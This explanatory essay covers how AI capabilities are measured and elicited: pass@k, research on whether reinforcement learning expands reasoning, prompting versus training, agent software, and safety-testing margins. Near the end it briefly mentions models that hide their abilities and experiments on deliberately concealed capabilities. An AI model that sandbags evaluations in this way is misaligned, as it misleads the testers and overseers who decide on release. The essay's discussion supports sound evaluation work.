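pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or 53 per cent. Treating 2 in 10 as the true chance that a sample is correct would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this simpler calculation underestimates pass@k on average, while the formula above does not.

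An average score on one try does not determine pass@k for a whole benchmark. A model that averages 2 per cent may have a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem, which gives a pass@100 of 87 per cent. Or it may always solve 2 per cent of the problems and never the rest, which gives a pass@100 of 2 per cent.

Real models fall between these extremes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested an open model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 per cent with one sample and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of solving each problem, it would have solved practically all of them with 250 samples, so its chance on many problems must have been close to zero.

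A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Programmers can run tests on 250 candidate programs and keep one that passes, but someone with 250 conflicting medical opinions has no similar way to choose. Random guessing can also produce a high pass@k. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99 per cent of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the 1,000 samples contained a correct answer for 44.3 per cent of the questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7 per cent. A user with a perfect checker could get the higher figure, but without a checker that figure is weak evidence of what the model knows.

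### Base models that catch up

Repeated sampling also helps show what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. In one form of this training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and software rewards those with a correct final answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with their starting versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the starting versions overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries.

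A newer experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, shows the same convergence on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. These are the percentages that a model with 4 billion parameters solved before and after training:

| Tries | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
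| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In one run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. For two competition problems, they also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that the base model could easily have written them.

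*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries and the training draws eight solutions at a time. All eight are wrong 92 per cent of the time, so there is no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can make the correct solution even rarer.

### Lucky answers and new methods

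The first reply to Yue and colleagues was that a base model given hundreds of tries may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if a model judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

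To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model had answered correctly on a school mathematics test, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. On the AIME problems, where guessing matters more, they could check only a handful. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success on AIME, but it can't explain the programming results, since a guessed program would rarely pass all the tests.

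Other researchers have looked for problems that a model can solve only after training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a model had to simplify logic circuits within a strict limit on answer length. The starting model had learned to remove one part at a time, which made its answers too long for the harder circuits, and it rarely solved them even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 tries by combining several steps into one. It also correctly used one shortcut that the training had never required.

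This is good evidence that training can combine familiar steps into a new method. But the old method failed because of the length limit, and the starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within that limit. Training therefore taught the model a shorter way to do something it could largely do already. A tester who raised the limit might have found much of the same ability without training.

The evidence for models that use tools is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on 100 questions in which the result of one search was needed to choose the next. With 64 tries at each question, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved five that the original model could not, and failed one that the original solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time. The comparison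 with a model trained to imitate worked examples is more convincing, because the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitator could not, and failed only one that the imitator solved.

Adding outside knowledge has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many tries both were given. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, but fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

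These studies suggest that training a model on its own answers mostly makes existing abilities reliable, sometimes combines them into new methods, and works poorly on problems the model never solves. The gain on a single try still matters to someone who asks one AIME question and cannot check the answer, because Zhang and colleagues' trained model is about twice as likely as the untrained one to answer correctly.

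### How far a prompt can replace training

If training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, a good prompt might do the same. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright". When they forced the base model to start with this word, its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3 per cent.

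Imitating the trained model's phrasing did not recover the rest of the gain. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a step, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The researchers then ran both models together and used the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. The base model could write most of a good solution but needed corrections at the right points, which a prompt written in advance cannot supply.

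METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar comparison with commercial models. It built agents, programs in which a language model uses tools over many steps, from successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (METR, 2024). According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. METR's own changes to prompts and tools brought a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Outside testers may therefore struggle to add much once a developer has trained a model well, though METR made only a modest effort to do so.

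The software around a model can also affect what it can do. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 review which estimated that some improvements made after the main training, including agent software, helped as much as using 10 to 100 times as much computing power in that training. But more elaborate software does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its standard agent software with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Neither product did better than METR's software, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

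These results are compatible, because giving a model tools for the first time can make a large difference even if one competent set of tools is about as good as another. It makes sense for testers to provide working tools and enough reasoning time before refining the software.

### Why safety testers look for the highest score

When researchers compare chatbots, under-elicitation may lead them to rank the wrong model first. In a safety test, it may lead a company to release a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack. METR notes that a model's dangerous abilities can also grow after the test if the developer or outsiders improve it, especially if outsiders steal its parameters. METR therefore suggests a safety margin. To use invented numbers, if a developer considers 50 per cent success on some test dangerous and expects later improvements to add as many as 15 points, it should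 act when the model reaches 35 per cent.

A margin based on ordinary models may be too small if a model does not show what it can do. In experiments with deliberately hidden abilities, prompting recovers them less reliably than further training does.

The European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers elicitation in its safety and security chapter. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. It lists methods such as more computing time, better agent software and tools, prompt engineering and further training. Developers should match the level of elicitation that people who might misuse the model could realistically manage, and test the model with tools that match those it is expected to be used with.

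The standard of realistic effort also helps to answer the objection that a tester can get almost any result out of almost any model with enough work, and that at some point the score measures the tester's work instead of the model. Yue and colleagues note that even picking words at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. Further training can teach a model the skill that the tester meant to measure, and agent software can do much of the task itself.

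One way to separate a model's ability from the tester's contribution is to repeat the test on a weaker model with the same tools, training examples and number of tries. If the weaker model does almost as well, the tester's work accounts for most of the result. For safety, however, the source of an ability matters less than how easily someone can obtain it. A model that becomes dangerous after a weekend of cheap training is a risk even if it was harmless before. Releasing a model adds little risk if that training would take a team of experts a year and they could use any other model instead.

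A commenter on the online essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* describes a dilemma for public testers. If they do too little elicitation, they create false confidence, but if they do a lot, they publish ways to make models more capable. Testers can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing their scores and the amount of effort behind them while keeping the most effective techniques private, although other researchers then cannot fully check the results.
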